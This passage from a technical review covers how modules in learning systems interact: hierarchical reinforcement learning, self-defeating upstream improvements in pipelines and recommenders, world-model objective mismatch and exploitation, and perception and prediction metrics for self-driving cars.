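Badly chosen stopping conditions can trap a robot in an endless loop, which is worse than a detour. Suppose the subtask for the next room ends when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves that room. From most positions a door is closer than the goal, so the robot goes back to the first room. The first room's subtask then sends it out again, and the cycle repeats. Dietterich reports that such mistakes are easy to make and can be hard to avoid in complex tasks. Checking each module separately would find nothing wrong, as with the delivery robot.

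*Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method that sets the reward for each exit automatically. A worker's reward is its manager's advantage, meaning how much better things turned out than the manager's values predicted. Suppose the manager's values predict a 15-step trip. Going through the near door takes 3 steps and leaves 12, as predicted, so the worker earns 0. Going through the far door takes 5 steps and leaves 4, which is 6 better than predicted, so the worker earns 6. The paper proves that, for teams of agents arranged in a hierarchy, maximising each worker's objective also maximises the global one. But the proof uses the true values of the manager's policy, and a manager in training has only estimates of them. The worker also loses the independence that reward hiding gave it, because its reward now depends on what the manager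 has learned.

### Managing a worker that is still learning

The worker in the two-door example has finished learning, but in practice both levels usually learn at the same time, so the effect of the manager's orders keeps changing. Suppose a manager orders a four-legged robot to move 5 metres east, and the untrained worker stumbles 1 metre. The program stores this result for the manager to learn from. The worker may later become able to cover the full 5 metres, but the stored record still links the order to a 1-metre stumble. Levy, Platt and colleagues point out in *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (2017) that exploration adds to the problem. Workers try random variations on their actions during training, so even a worker whose policy has stopped changing will respond inconsistently to the same order.

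*Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Nachum, Lee and colleagues, 2018) presents a method, HIRO, that relabels outdated records. The manager regularly sets a target position for the robot's body and limbs, and the worker's reward at each step is minus its distance from that target. Before the manager learns from an old record, the program replaces the order in it with one that would probably make the present worker move as the old worker did. It picks the best of ten candidates: the original order, the movement that resulted, and eight random variations on that movement. In the example, "5 metres east" would probably become something close to "1 metre east", which accurately describes how the present worker would respond.

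HIRO was a large advance in 2018. The tests used a simulated four-legged robot called Ant, and each run lasted 10 million steps. HIRO's best policies succeeded in 99% of attempts at a maze (Ant Maze), 92% of attempts at pushing a block out of the way (Ant Push), and 66% of attempts at pushing a block into a gap to cross it (Ant Fall). Without relabelling, the agent often did quite well but was clearly worse on the two block tasks.

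Another way to stop the worker changing is to train it first and then freeze it. This hurt performance on the harder tasks, because different stages needed different skills and the frozen worker could not learn them as they came up. On a simpler task, collecting apples while avoiding bombs, freezing the worker worked better than HIRO. Nachum and colleagues took this as a sign that relabelling had not fully solved the problem.

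Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), developed by Levy and colleagues, relabels more simply. If the manager ordered the worker to A and the worker ended up at B, HAC changes the record to show B as the order. The manager therefore learns as if its worker were already perfect, and the worker's progress no longer affects the records. Levy and colleagues reported that HAC beat HIRO on three simulated robot tasks. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compared only the two methods' relabelling, over five runs of Ant Maze. Both kinds sped up learning, and HIRO's did better. Both findings can be true, because HAC differs from HIRO in other ways that may explain its wins.

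### Subgoals out of reach

With HAC's relabelling alone, every record shows the worker arriving where the manager sent it, so the manager never learns that some places are out of reach. It could set a subgoal on the far side of the maze, and nothing in the records would count against that choice. HAC therefore tests some of the manager's subgoals. During a test, the worker stops exploring, and the manager receives a penalty if the worker misses the subgoal, as shown in the pseudo-code in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* (2018). *Learning Functionally Decomposed Hierarchies for Continuous Control Tasks with Path Planning* (2020) adopted both the relabelling and the tests and found them effective.

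A subgoal can also be within reach but unreliable. *S3* (Srivastava and Jerath, 2026) gives the example of a narrow doorway and a nearby hallway junction. The worker can reach either, but it is more likely to reach the junction. The method trains an extra network to predict the range of places where the worker might end up after each subgoal, and it penalizes the manager more when that range is wider. The penalty enters the reward as a difference between one decision and the next, so most of it cancels out over an episode. This is meant to speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

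The table shows how often S3, HIRO and HRAC reached the final goal. HRAC restricts the manager to subgoals the worker can reach within a set number of steps. Each method had five runs of 5 million steps.

| Task | S3 | HIRO | HRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Fall | 37.4% | 5.9% | 0% |
| Ant Push | 18.6% | 13.4% | 18.0% |
| Ant Maze | 82.7% | 79.0% | 83.2% |

Only the difference on Ant Fall is clear. On Ant Push the standard errors are 10 points or more, so the three methods are effectively tied. HIRO's scores on the block tasks are far below the 66% and 92% in the 2018 paper, which reported the best policies from runs twice as long. S3 may therefore learn Ant Fall faster without ending up much better at it.

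Ant Push also shows how a worker can meet a subgoal as specified but defeat its purpose. In HIRO, the worker's target covers only the robot's own body and limbs, so the position of the block does not affect its reward. If the manager sets a target beyond the block, the worker can get closer by pushing the block ahead of it. Its reward rises until the block jams the passage, which may put the final goal permanently out of reach. S3 steers the manager away from subgoals with such uncertain results and leaves the worker's reward unchanged. Srivastava and Jerath plotted where the worker ended up at different points in training. Early on, many of the positions were in the zone from which a push would jam the block. By the end, they formed a tight cluster outside it.

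A manager rewarded for predictable results might order the worker to stay where it is, because that order has the most predictable result. The plots suggest that this did not happen, since the worker's final positions moved closer to the manager's targets as training went on. A task whose only route goes through the narrow doorway would be a harder test.

### Options that shrink or swell

Many of these failures arise because the worker's reward differs from the manager's. *The Option-Critic Architecture* (2016) instead trains both levels on the global reward alone. The lower level consists of options, each with a policy and a stopping rule that are learned together. If continuing an option in a given state is worth less than the average over all the options, training makes the option more likely to stop there.

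Training every module only on the task's reward removes the conflict between rewards, but it often removes the hierarchy too. In some runs, options shrink until they stop after every step, while in others one option runs for the whole episode and the rest go unused. *Learnings Options End-to-End for Continuous Action Tasks* (2017) attributes the shrinking to the fact that an agent can solve any task of this kind optimally by choosing single actions, so keeping longer options does not raise the best return it can achieve. Options can also be harder to train without local rewards. HIRO's developers tried several versions of option-critic on their robot tasks, and none performed reasonably. They suggest that this was mainly because options trained only on the task's reward had trouble learning to walk. A worker with its own reward gets useful feedback before the robot has ever reached the final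 goal.

The usual remedy for shrinking options is a penalty for switching, which *When Waiting is not an Option* (2017) calls a deliberation cost. The agent switches only if the new option is better by more than the penalty. If the penalty is too small, the options still shrink, and if it is too large, the agent keeps an option it should drop. With a penalty of 5, for example, the agent keeps an option worth 10 when an alternative is worth 12.

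*Opportunity-Cost Option-Critic* (Ammoura, Kayal and Daher, 2026) replaces the fixed charge with one that depends on the situation. The charge is the amount by which the current option beats the best alternative, or zero if it doesn't. An option worth 10 has a charge of 3 when the best alternative is worth 7, and no charge when the best alternative is worth 12. The agent has to learn this charge, but Ammoura and colleagues show that it cannot do so by maximising its return, because a charge can only reduce the return and training would push it to zero. They instead train the charge to match the gap in value.

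In a navigation task called Pinball, the target moved after 250 episodes. In the first ten episodes after that, agents with the adjustable charge succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 18% for agents with a fixed charge, averaged over ten runs. In a simpler grid of four rooms, every method completed every test episode, so the adjustable charge mainly helps agents adapt to change.

### How much of the benefit comes from the hierarchy?

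These repairs are worth making only if hierarchies can do something that simpler agents cannot. Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) tested this on four tasks with the simulated Ant robot in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* HIRO did well on them, while ordinary single-level agents made almost no progress.

The researchers first trained a single-level "shadow" agent alongside HIRO, the hierarchical agent. The shadow agent had no manager and no subgoals, but 30% of its training experience came from HIRO. It also learned from rewards added up over several steps, which had not helped a single-level agent on their own. The shadow agent matched HIRO on three tasks and did slightly worse on Ant Maze. This showed that a single-level agent could learn these tasks once it had useful experience, but had lacked a good way of exploring.

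The researchers then replaced the hierarchy's exploration with two simpler schemes. One alternated between an agent trained on the task and an agent trained to reach random places. The other trained five agents on the task and switched between them at random. Neither had a manager, but each kept one agent in control for several steps at a time. Each scheme performed about as well as HIRO on all but one task, where it did worse. In 1993, Dayan and Hinton had also credited exploration for their feudal agent's speed late in training.

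Using separate networks did help. Performance fell when the researchers merged them into one, both in HIRO and in the simpler schemes, where no module set goals for another.

The shadow agent results suggest that an engineer worried about conflicting rewards could use a manager and worker to gather experience, then deploy a single-level agent trained on the global reward, which has no subgoals to misread. Nachum and colleagues caution that their conclusions cover only a few designs and tasks. They also did not test whether a hierarchy's skills transfer to new tasks, where reusable workers should help most.

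The 2026 experiments do not settle whether an agent needs a hierarchy. The S3 study compared its method only with other hierarchical ones, so its gain on Ant Fall does not show that a single-level agent with good exploration would have failed. The Pinball experiment used a goal that moves during training, which the 2019 study did not examine. Its result is evidence that a better switching rule helps an agent that already has options, but not that the agent needed options.

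## Can improving one stage of a pipeline make the whole system worse?

The worker that left by the near door did its own job perfectly but made the trip longer. Similarly, a change that raises one pipeline stage's score can make later stages perform worse, because they depend on its output.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Fixes That Fail*, call this a self-defeating improvement. An engineer replaces an upstream module with one that does better on that module's own test, then retrains every downstream module on the new outputs. The improvement is self-defeating if at least one downstream module still does worse on its test than it did before. The definition includes retraining because almost any upstream change can hurt the performance of a module trained on the old outputs, and retraining may reverse that loss.

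### Where the loss comes from

Wu and colleagues take the downstream module's error, measured above the lowest error that any system could achieve, and split it into three parts:

downstream error = upstream error + approximation error + estimation error

Upstream error is the error that would remain even if the downstream module made the best possible use of its inputs. It rises when the upstream module discards information the downstream module needs. For example, a module that tells cats from dogs may improve by describing all dogs in the same way, which makes its descriptions useless to a downstream module that identifies breeds. Retraining the downstream module cannot recover the missing information.

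The other two parts can rise even when the new outputs contain everything the downstream module needs. Approximation error rises if the best rule for using those outputs is too complicated for the module to represent. Suppose the downstream module can only separate two classes of points with a straight line. The old upstream module may have put the points in slightly wrong places, where a straight line happened to separate them well. If the new one puts them in the right places, it may take a curve to separate them. Estimation error rises if the module could represent the right rule but has too few training examples to find it.

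A module that depends on two upstream modules can also suffer because their mistakes no longer complement each other. Suppose it has to answer yes or no about four equally common kinds of input, and it sees only the answers of the two upstream modules:

| Input | Correct answer | First module | Second module | First module, improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No | No |
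| C | No | Yes | No | No |
| D | No | No | Yes | No |

At first, each upstream module is right half the time, but the downstream module can be right every time by answering yes when the two upstream answers match and no when they differ. The improvement raises the first module's accuracy to 75%, but the upstream modules now give the same pair of answers for inputs B and C. The downstream module therefore has to get one of those inputs wrong, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 75%. Wu and colleagues call this part of the upstream error the compatibility error.

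### Better disparities, worse car detection

Wu and colleagues found self-defeating improvements in a system that locates cars and pedestrians with two cameras side by side. An object appears at slightly different positions in the two images, and this shift, called the disparity, is larger for nearer objects. The first module estimates the disparity at every pixel. A fixed formula turns the estimates into a cloud of 3D points. One detector for cars and another for pedestrians then take the points and the images as input.

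The researchers scored the first module on its average disparity error, where lower is better. The old version, trained to minimise depth errors, scored 1.28, and a new version, trained to minimise disparity errors, scored 1.21. The researchers tried each version with two detector designs. The table shows the detectors' average precision at placing 3D boxes around their targets, where higher is better.

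| Detector | Old disparities | New disparities | Perfect disparities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars, Point-RCNN | 39.91 | 38.75 | 68.06 |
| Cars, Frustum PointNet | 33.64 | 32.78 | 55.46 |
| Pedestrians, Point-RCNN | 34.42 | 27.64 | 55.19 |
| Pedestrians, Frustum PointNet | 43.02 | 43.10 | 62.16 |

Both car detectors got about one point worse, probably because the disparity score gives too little weight to distant objects. If an object's depth in metres is 400 divided by its disparity in pixels, a one-pixel error misplaces an object 10 metres away by about a quarter of a metre, but an object 40 metres away by about 4 metres. The disparity score counts these errors equally, and most of the cars were fairly far away. With the new module, the error fell from 1.32 to 1.21 within 20 metres but rose from about 1.1 to 1.2 at greater distances.

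The drop for pedestrians needs another explanation, because the researchers tested those detectors only on pedestrians within 20 metres, where the new disparities were better. But they had trained the detectors on pedestrians at all distances, and the distant ones now had noisier shapes. When they trained only on nearby pedestrians, the new disparities raised Point-RCNN's score from 30.53 to 34.20 and Frustum PointNet's from 44.10 to 46.14. The detectors trained on all distances had therefore failed to learn from useful information in the new disparities.

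Perfect disparities would have raised every score by a wide margin, so accuracy does help the detectors. But the average error doesn't show whether accuracy has improved in the places that matter for detection. Similarly, a better detector does not guarantee a better driver, because detection is only one stage of driving. Engineers can sometimes solve the detectors' problem by passing their gradients back to the disparity module. But an upstream module may belong to a cloud provider, or serve hundreds of downstream modules with conflicting requirements.

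### Shortlists that leave out the best item

Platforms such as YouTube, LinkedIn and Pinterest choose recommendations in two stages, because running their most accurate model on every item would take too long. Several fast modules, called nominators, each propose items from a pool, and a slower ranker chooses among the proposals. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2021), in *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems*, analysed these systems in terms of regret, which is the reward lost by not recommending the best item. Total regret is the sum of two parts:

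total regret = nominator regret + ranker regret

nominator regret = value of the best item − value of the best item on the shortlist

ranker regret = value of the best item on the shortlist − value of the recommended item

If the best item is worth 10, the best item on the shortlist is worth 7, and the ranker picks one worth 6, the total regret is 4. The nominators account for 3 of this, so a perfect ranker would reduce the regret by only 1.

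Hron and colleagues proved that engineers can safely train the ranker as if it worked alone, provided its learning algorithm can cope with options chosen by an adversary. Nominators are harder to train because users respond only to the item the ranker shows them, so a nominator often gets no feedback on its own proposals. Each nominator can learn either from every recommendation the system makes, including items outside its pool ("training-on-all"), or only from recommended items in its pool ("training-on-own").

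Either method can fail where the other succeeds. One of the paper's examples has three items worth 1/4, 1/2 and 1. The first nominator can propose only item 1, and the second can propose item 2 or item 3. The second nominator uses only some of the items' features, so it has two adjustable numbers, x and y. Its estimated values must be −y for item 1, x for item 2 and y for item 3.

Training-on-own gives x = 1/2 and y = 1, so the second nominator correctly proposes item 3. Training-on-all also makes it fit item 1, which would require y = −1/4. The value that minimizes the squared error across both items is y = 3/8. The nominator then scores item 3 below item 2, so it proposes item 2 and the best item never reaches the ranker. Even with a perfect ranker, the system earns 1/2 per recommendation, whereas picking one of the three items at random would earn 0.58 on average.

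A second example reverses the result. Four items are worth 3/4, 1, 1/6 and 7/8, and the second nominator can propose any of the last three. It must estimate the value of items 1 and 2 as −y, item 3 as x and item 4 as y. Training-on-own gives x = 1/6 and y = −1/16, so the nominator estimates item 2 at only 1/16 and proposes item 3, which is the worst. Training-on-all also includes item 1, whose high value lowers y to −7/24. This raises the estimate for item 2 to 7/24, so the nominator proposes item 2.

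More data would not help in either case, because the estimates have already settled on the wrong values. The proof puts such systems on a par with random guessing in the sense that their average regret never shrinks to zero. The examples are extreme, since Hron and colleagues chose the pools to make the training methods fail, and designers can usually choose better ones.

The researchers also tested two-stage systems on Amazon product reviews. The system chose from 100 categories and earned 1 point if the product belonged to the one it chose. The ranker used 400 features of the text, while each nominator used a random subset of them. Two-stage systems did better than single-stage systems that used the nominators' limited features, and adding nominators helped further. Most of the regret came from the shortlist when there were few nominators and from the ranker when there were many.

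That change does not show that the nominators had become good, because a long enough shortlist can make up for poor nominators. About 10% of the options earned the point, so ten nominators guessing at random from separate pools would put at least one correct option on the shortlist about 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

Hron and colleagues' solution is to learn the pools instead of setting them in advance. They trained the nominators together as a mixture of experts, in which a gating mechanism learns how much weight to give each nominator's prediction for each user and item. Each nominator can then specialise in the items it predicts well. With 10 or 20 nominators, this usually beat random pools on both the precision and the recall of the top five suggestions. It tended to do worse with the smallest training set, 100 examples per category, probably because of overfitting. They could not test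 it on a production system.

### How a better ranker can make things worse

Recommenders also have to explore, since they can learn the value of an unfamiliar item only by showing it to someone. A standard method, LinUCB, recommends the item with the highest sum of estimated value and a bonus that grows with the uncertainty of the estimate. LinUCB is close to optimal for a single-stage system, but Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2020) showed in *Exploration in two-stage recommender systems* that it can fail badly when the nominators and the ranker each use it independently.

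In their example, items 1, 2 and 3 are worth 1/2, 1/4 and 3/4. One nominator can propose only item 1, while the other chooses between items 2 and 3. The ranker is already trained well enough to predict all three values accurately, but the nominators are new. After the system has recommended item 3 a few times, the second nominator's estimate of its value is fairly certain, so item 2 now has the larger bonus and the nominator proposes it. The ranker recommends item 1 instead because it is worth more. The second nominator therefore gets no data on item 2, so that item's bonus stays large and the nominator keeps proposing it. The system loses 1/4 on nearly every recommendation by showing item 1 rather than item 3.

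A less experienced ranker would sometimes try item 2, and the nominator would learn to avoid it. In simulations averaged over 400 runs, training the ranker more beforehand made the two-stage system perform worse. This is an unusually clear example of how improving one module can harm the whole system. It happens without conflicting rewards, because every module learns from the same user feedback.

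The fix takes three lines of code. Whenever a nominator has higher uncertainty than the ranker about the item it just proposed, the program adjusts the nominator's estimate and uncertainty for that item to match the ranker's. In the example, the deadlock ends once the nominator has proposed each item in its pool, even if the ranker rejected them all. With this change, a better-trained ranker improved the system's performance.

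### When better predictions stop helping the planner

Many agents have a world model, a module that predicts what will happen after each possible action. A planner can test sequences of actions in the world model and choose the one with the highest predicted reward. Developers can also train a policy inside the world model, using it as a simulator. They usually train the world model to predict accurately, without considering how good the resulting plans are. Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named this gap between accurate prediction and good planning in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*.

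Lambert and colleagues trained 1,000 world models for balancing a pole on a cart and 2,400 for a simulated running robot called Half-Cheetah. Models that better predicted data from expert runs tended to earn more reward, but there was no clear trend for data covering the whole range of situations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) puts the lowest correlation on Half-Cheetah at 0.07.

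The researchers then searched for a world model that predicted well but led to poor control. They took a model that earned a reward of 176 on the pole task and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its weights. The reward fell to 98, while the model's accuracy score improved slightly. This shows that a model can score well on the usual accuracy test and still lead to bad plans, but it doesn't show that ordinary training often produces such a model.

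More recently, Cheung and He (2026) studied ordinary training in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*. They gave a world model extra training on PushT, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target. One pass through the training data cut prediction error by 32% and raised planning success from 90.0% to 94.4%. Over the next four passes, error fell by a further 11%, but success stayed about the same. Across the 15 saved versions of the model from this period, the correlation between error and success was −0.01.

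In parts of the workspace where training data was sparse, success began at 80% and also stopped rising after the first pass, even though the planner still had room to improve. On a navigation task called TwoRoom, a 93% cut in error changed success by −0.7 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. These results show that the world model's score can stop being informative, but not that raising it does harm. Some evidence of harm comes from LunarLander, a simulated landing task, where *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026) reports that prediction error can keep falling while the planner's reward rises, peaks and then collapses.

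The mismatch arises partly because rewards often depend on a few moments. Liu and Tang (2026), in *Events, Not Pixels*, studied world models that generate the next 60 frames of Atari games. They replaced some imagined frames with real ones and measured how much this corrected the predicted return. Replacing the steps around events, where the player scored or the game ended, removed a median of 70% of the error. Replacing the same number of random steps removed 17%, and replacing the steps with the largest pixel errors removed 15%. Event frames looked as accurate as the others, so a picture-quality score gives developers little warning when the model misses a goal in Pong.

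Researchers have proposed giving more weight to errors that affect decisions. Lambert and colleagues gave more weight to errors near the best sequence of actions, which helped when data was scarce but required knowing that sequence in advance. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) describes value-aware learning, which weights each error by its effect on estimates of future reward. It also argues that judging world models by video quality repeats the old mismatch. *Mismatched No More* goes further and proposes a joint objective for the world model and the policy.

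### Policies that exploit a world model

A planner can also make the mismatch worse because it searches for actions with high predicted rewards, and some of those predictions are high only because the world model is wrong. An error that affects one situation in a thousand hardly changes average accuracy, but a thorough search may still find it.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) defines a world model as exploitable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from reality. The paper proves that when policies can vary continuously, every world model is exploitable unless it rates all policies equally or ranks them exactly as reality does. So unless it rates all policies equally, a model with a wrong ranking can't make only the less harmful mistake of rating two policies as equal when one is better. The proof does not show that training will find a pair the model ranks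 backwards, or that the mistake will do much harm.

The paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan before costly reversals become possible. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and a designer will tolerate a reversal unless the model and reality each favour their preferred policy by more than 1 point of return. Let δ be the largest gap between the model's probability for any outcome and the true probability. The agent is safe if

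1/(1 − γ) ≤ 1 + 1/√δ

The left side is roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. With δ = 0.01, the limit is 11 steps. To plan over 100 steps with the same tolerance, the agent needs a model about 100 times as accurate. These limits cover the worst case, and many real errors will do less damage.

Robots provide vivid examples. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) trained a humanoid robot's policy to lift a box by its handle, entirely inside a learned world model. In one exploit, the policy moved the hand into a lifting pose and the imagined box teleported into its grasp. In another, the hand stayed at a distance and pulled the box with what the researchers call an "invisible force".

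Amigo and colleagues ran the exploiting policies on the real robot, where these tricks could not work, and used the recordings to correct the world model. They did this seven times, adding 4.4 hours of data to the original 16.5. The final policy lifted the real box in 8 of 10 attempts, which shows that a policy trained in a corrected world model can work on a real robot. A policy trained by imitating demonstrations succeeded in 7, so the test does not show a clear advantage over imitation.

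*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tries to limit exploitation during training. Its world model predicts video for robots that follow written instructions. Errors build up as the video gets longer, so the method starts some imagined attempts close to the critical moment, such as just before a grasp. It also updates the world model with data from the improved policy, whose actions differ from those in the original data. Average success on the simulated LIBERO tasks rose from 40.5% to 69.5%. An earlier method that treated the world model as an ordinary simulator reached 50.9% with the same amount of real data and did not improve success on the longest tasks. *HaWMPO* instead adds a module that scores imagined trajectories for hallucination and uses the score in training.

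### Telling exploitation from poor fit

A policy exploits a world model when training moves the policy towards the model's errors, so its imagined reward rises without a matching rise in its real reward. A false prediction of success is not enough to show this. In an example from *Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026), a world model predicts that a robot will lift a cup and empty it, but the same actions fail in a simulator. The model may have been wrong about actions the policy would have chosen anyway.

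The humanoid's tricks fit this description, as do some policies in *PlayWorld* (2026), which partly collapsed into actions that scored well in the model but made no sense in reality. *PlayWorld* also reports that such errors did not always prevent real improvement. In *Dream-MPC* (2026), predicted and actual returns differed only slightly on a simulated swinging task. The paper suggests this is likely because the planner looked only a short way ahead and replanned at every step, which left errors little time to build up.

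Other results suggest that accuracy still matters, especially for poor models. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) compared three world models on object-handling tasks. Training in the least accurate one raised robot policies' success by only 0.8 percentage points, compared with 13.8 and 33.4 for the two better ones. This fits Cheung and He's finding, since their planner also benefited from the first large cut in error. *WoVR+* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.97 between success in a world model and on a real robot, across six combinations of task and policy. But the researchers measured this before training any policy in that world model, so it is weak evidence about a policy that has trained there long enough to exploit the model's errors.

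The failures in car detection and recommendation came from poor fit. The disparity module's score did not depend on the detectors, and the nominators' scores did not depend on the ranker's choices. Objective mismatch is also poor fit when a more accurate world model fails to improve the plans, but it becomes exploitation when the planner or policy gets a higher predicted reward because the world model is wrong. The whole system then performs worse, though the world model's own score may not drop.

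Engineers can often fix poor fit permanently, for example by training the pedestrian detector on the right distances or sharing the ranker's estimates with the nominators. Exploitation is more likely to return. A corrected world model still has errors, and further training gives the policy another chance to find them, which is why Amigo and colleagues needed more than one round of corrections.

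## What have self-driving cars and robots shown about modular and end-to-end design?

The disparity module in the last section did better on its own test but made the car detectors worse. With self-driving cars, researchers can trace such effects through to the driving itself, because developers score each stage separately and can also score the whole drive.

### What each stage passes on

Kapse (2026), in *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures*, lists the usual stages as sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control. Apart from sensing, each has its own output and its own customary score:

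| Stage | What it passes on | Usual score |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | A position, size and type for each object | Average precision, which rewards finding real objects and not inventing false ones |
| Prediction | One or more likely paths for each road user | Distance from the path the road user really took |
| Planning | The car's own path and speed for the next few seconds | Closeness to a human driver's path, or a mixture of safety, progress and comfort |
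| Control | Steering, throttle and brake commands | How closely the car follows the plan |

Modular driving systems lose much information between stages. Kapse points out that a detector typically passes on only a box and a label, without the surrounding context. A box marked "cyclist" doesn't show that the cyclist is looking over her shoulder and about to turn.

The standard prediction score is the average displacement error (ADE), the mean distance between the predicted and true positions. If a prediction is off by 0, 1 and 2 metres at three moments, its ADE is 1 metre. Many predictors output six possible paths, and the benchmark scores only the one closest to the true path. A predictor can therefore score well even if it gave that path the lowest probability of the six.

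Developers can test a planner in two ways. In an open-loop test, the planner proposes a path for a recorded scene and a program scores it, but the car never drives it. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives a simulated car, and its decisions affect the situations it faces next.

### Mistakes that matter to the planner

Average precision gives the same penalty for missing a parked car far down the road as for missing one that is braking just ahead. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, proposed scoring a detector by how much its mistakes would change the car's plan. They trained a neural network on about 1.2 million recorded trajectories to predict where a car will drive, given the objects around it. To score a detector, they run this planner once with the true objects and once with the detected ones. The score, called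 PKL, measures how far apart the two resulting forecasts are:

PKL = sum over future moments of KL(forecast from true objects ‖ forecast from detected objects)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Suppose that when the planner is given the true objects, it assigns a 90% probability to driving on and 10% to stopping. If the detector wrongly reports a truck straight ahead and these probabilities swap, the divergence is 0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76. If it wrongly reports a truck in a nearby car park and the probabilities stay the same, the divergence is 0.

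Philion and colleagues then showed people pairs of faulty detections that PKL and the standard score ranked differently, and asked which was more dangerous. Across 75 scenes and 730 responses, people chose the one PKL rated worse 79% of the time. Some people's comments suggested that they had not understood the task, and the study measured how dangerous the errors looked in short clips, not whether they caused crashes. Faults in the planner also affect the score. *Transcendental Idealism of Planner* (2023) cautions that such scores are comparable only when they come from the same planner.

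The older scores are still in use. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes the standard detection and tracking metrics as treating all errors equally, and proposes measuring how much effort the car would need to avoid a collision after each error.

Better detection usually helps, though. In *Beyond the Benchmark* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026), engineers adapted three published detectors to a new car's cameras. They tested each detector before and after adaptation with two planners in 16-second simulated drives. The planners were PDM-Closed, which follows hand-written rules, and Diffusion Planner, which learned from data. The last two columns show the percentage of drives with no collision, stall, broken traffic rule or departure from the road.

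| Detections given to the planner | Precision | PDM-Closed | Diffusion Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| StreamPETR, original | 0.029 | 71.4 | 48.0 |
| StreamPETR, adapted | 0.450 | 79.9 | 60.7 |
| Sparse4D, original | 0.346 | 79.9 | 56.1 |
| Sparse4D, adapted | 0.446 | 80.5 | 58.0 |
| Autoware's detector, original | 0.204 | 76.3 | 59.4 |
| Autoware's detector, adapted | 0.405 | 82.4 | 58.9 |
| True objects | – | 89.7 | 56.8 |

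Adapting the detector raised success in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, success fell by half a point, which could easily be noise. That drop is also not a self-defeating improvement in the strict sense, since nobody retrained the planner on the new detections. More surprisingly, the last row shows that Diffusion Planner did worse with the true objects than with four of the six imperfect detectors, so an engineer who judged perception by this planner's driving would sometimes prefer the less accurate input.

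Another approach uses the planner to choose where perception looks. *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) describes a system that gives the planner hypothetical objects to find where a real one would change its decision, then runs the detector there. The test used 155 simulated routes that required braking, with three versions of the traffic on each. The guided system had the fewest unnecessary hard stops and the fewest failures to brake when necessary. The experiment kept steering separate and measured only braking, so it did not test overall safety.

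### Accurate predictions and good driving

Prediction has produced the clearest gap between how well a stage scores and how well the car drives. In *What Truly Matters in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Driving?*, Tran, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested eight predictors in a simulated car, ranging from a rule that everything keeps its present speed to large neural networks. They ran each predictor with a simple planner, RVO, and a more sophisticated one, DESPOT, and scored the driving on safety, speed and smoothness.

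A predictor's ADE on recorded data did not correlate significantly with how well the car drove. With DESPOT, predictors with larger errors tended to drive better, though the researchers drew no conclusions from this trend. When they measured ADE during the simulated drives, it correlated strongly with driving performance.

Tran and colleagues attribute most of the difference to a "dynamics gap". In a recording, the other drivers have already reacted to what the recording car did. On the road, a predictor that expects a pedestrian to step out makes the car slow down, and the pedestrian may then cross because the car has slowed. They calculate that this gap accounts for 77.0% of the mismatch with RVO and 70.3% with DESPOT. These figures come from changing one factor at a time and recording the change in correlation, so the percentages for different factors can add up to more than 100%. With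 RVO, counting the best of several predicted paths changed the correlation by 0.70, compared with 0.77 for the dynamics gap, and the two together exceed the full mismatch of 1.00.

The researchers also found that slow predictors leave the planner less time. With the simulator running in real time, the constant-speed rule took 1 millisecond per prediction and had a driving score of 0.753. HiVT, a neural network, took 24 milliseconds and scored 0.616, and a nearest-neighbour method took 224 milliseconds and scored 0.526. When the researchers slowed the simulation about thirtyfold, HiVT's score rose to 0.753 and the constant-speed rule's score barely changed. This is close to a real conflict of incentives, because a predictor scored only on accuracy has an incentive to use more computing time, which leaves less for the planner.

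Bouzidi, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Loop*, repeated the comparison with newer predictors in 50 difficult traffic scenes. One planner used only the most probable path for each road user, while the other, a contingency planner, prepared for several. The researchers also tested smaller versions of the predictors, including a version of MotionTransformer (MTR) with 86% fewer parameters. Driving scores run from 0 to 1.

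| Predictor | Error on recorded data (m) | Driving score, one-path planner | Driving score, contingency planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect predictions | 0 | 0.746 | 0.881 |
| Wayformer | 0.50 | 0.654 | 0.837 |
| MTR | 0.60 | 0.697 | 0.818 |
| MTR-Mini | 0.64 | 0.697 | 0.850 |
| Autobot | 0.60 | 0.585 | 0.790 |
| Simple motion rules | over 2 | 0.697 | 0.748 |

With the contingency planner, the small MTR drove better than the full-size one, but the difference in collision rate, 2% against 8%, was only one collision against four in 50 scenes. With the one-path planner, the two models tied. The planner's effect is easier to trust, because every predictor did better with the contingency planner. The one-path planner crashed in 12% of scenes even with perfect predictions, and simple motion rules did as well with it as MTR did.

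Other road users in this experiment followed their recorded paths whatever the car did, so their reactions can't explain the mismatch, and the dynamics gap is not the only cause. Bouzidi and colleagues found that unsteady predictions were part of the problem for the one-path planner. Autobot kept changing which path it rated most likely, so the planner kept changing its plan and the car moved jerkily. Tran and colleagues had found that unsteadiness had little effect, but they used different planners.

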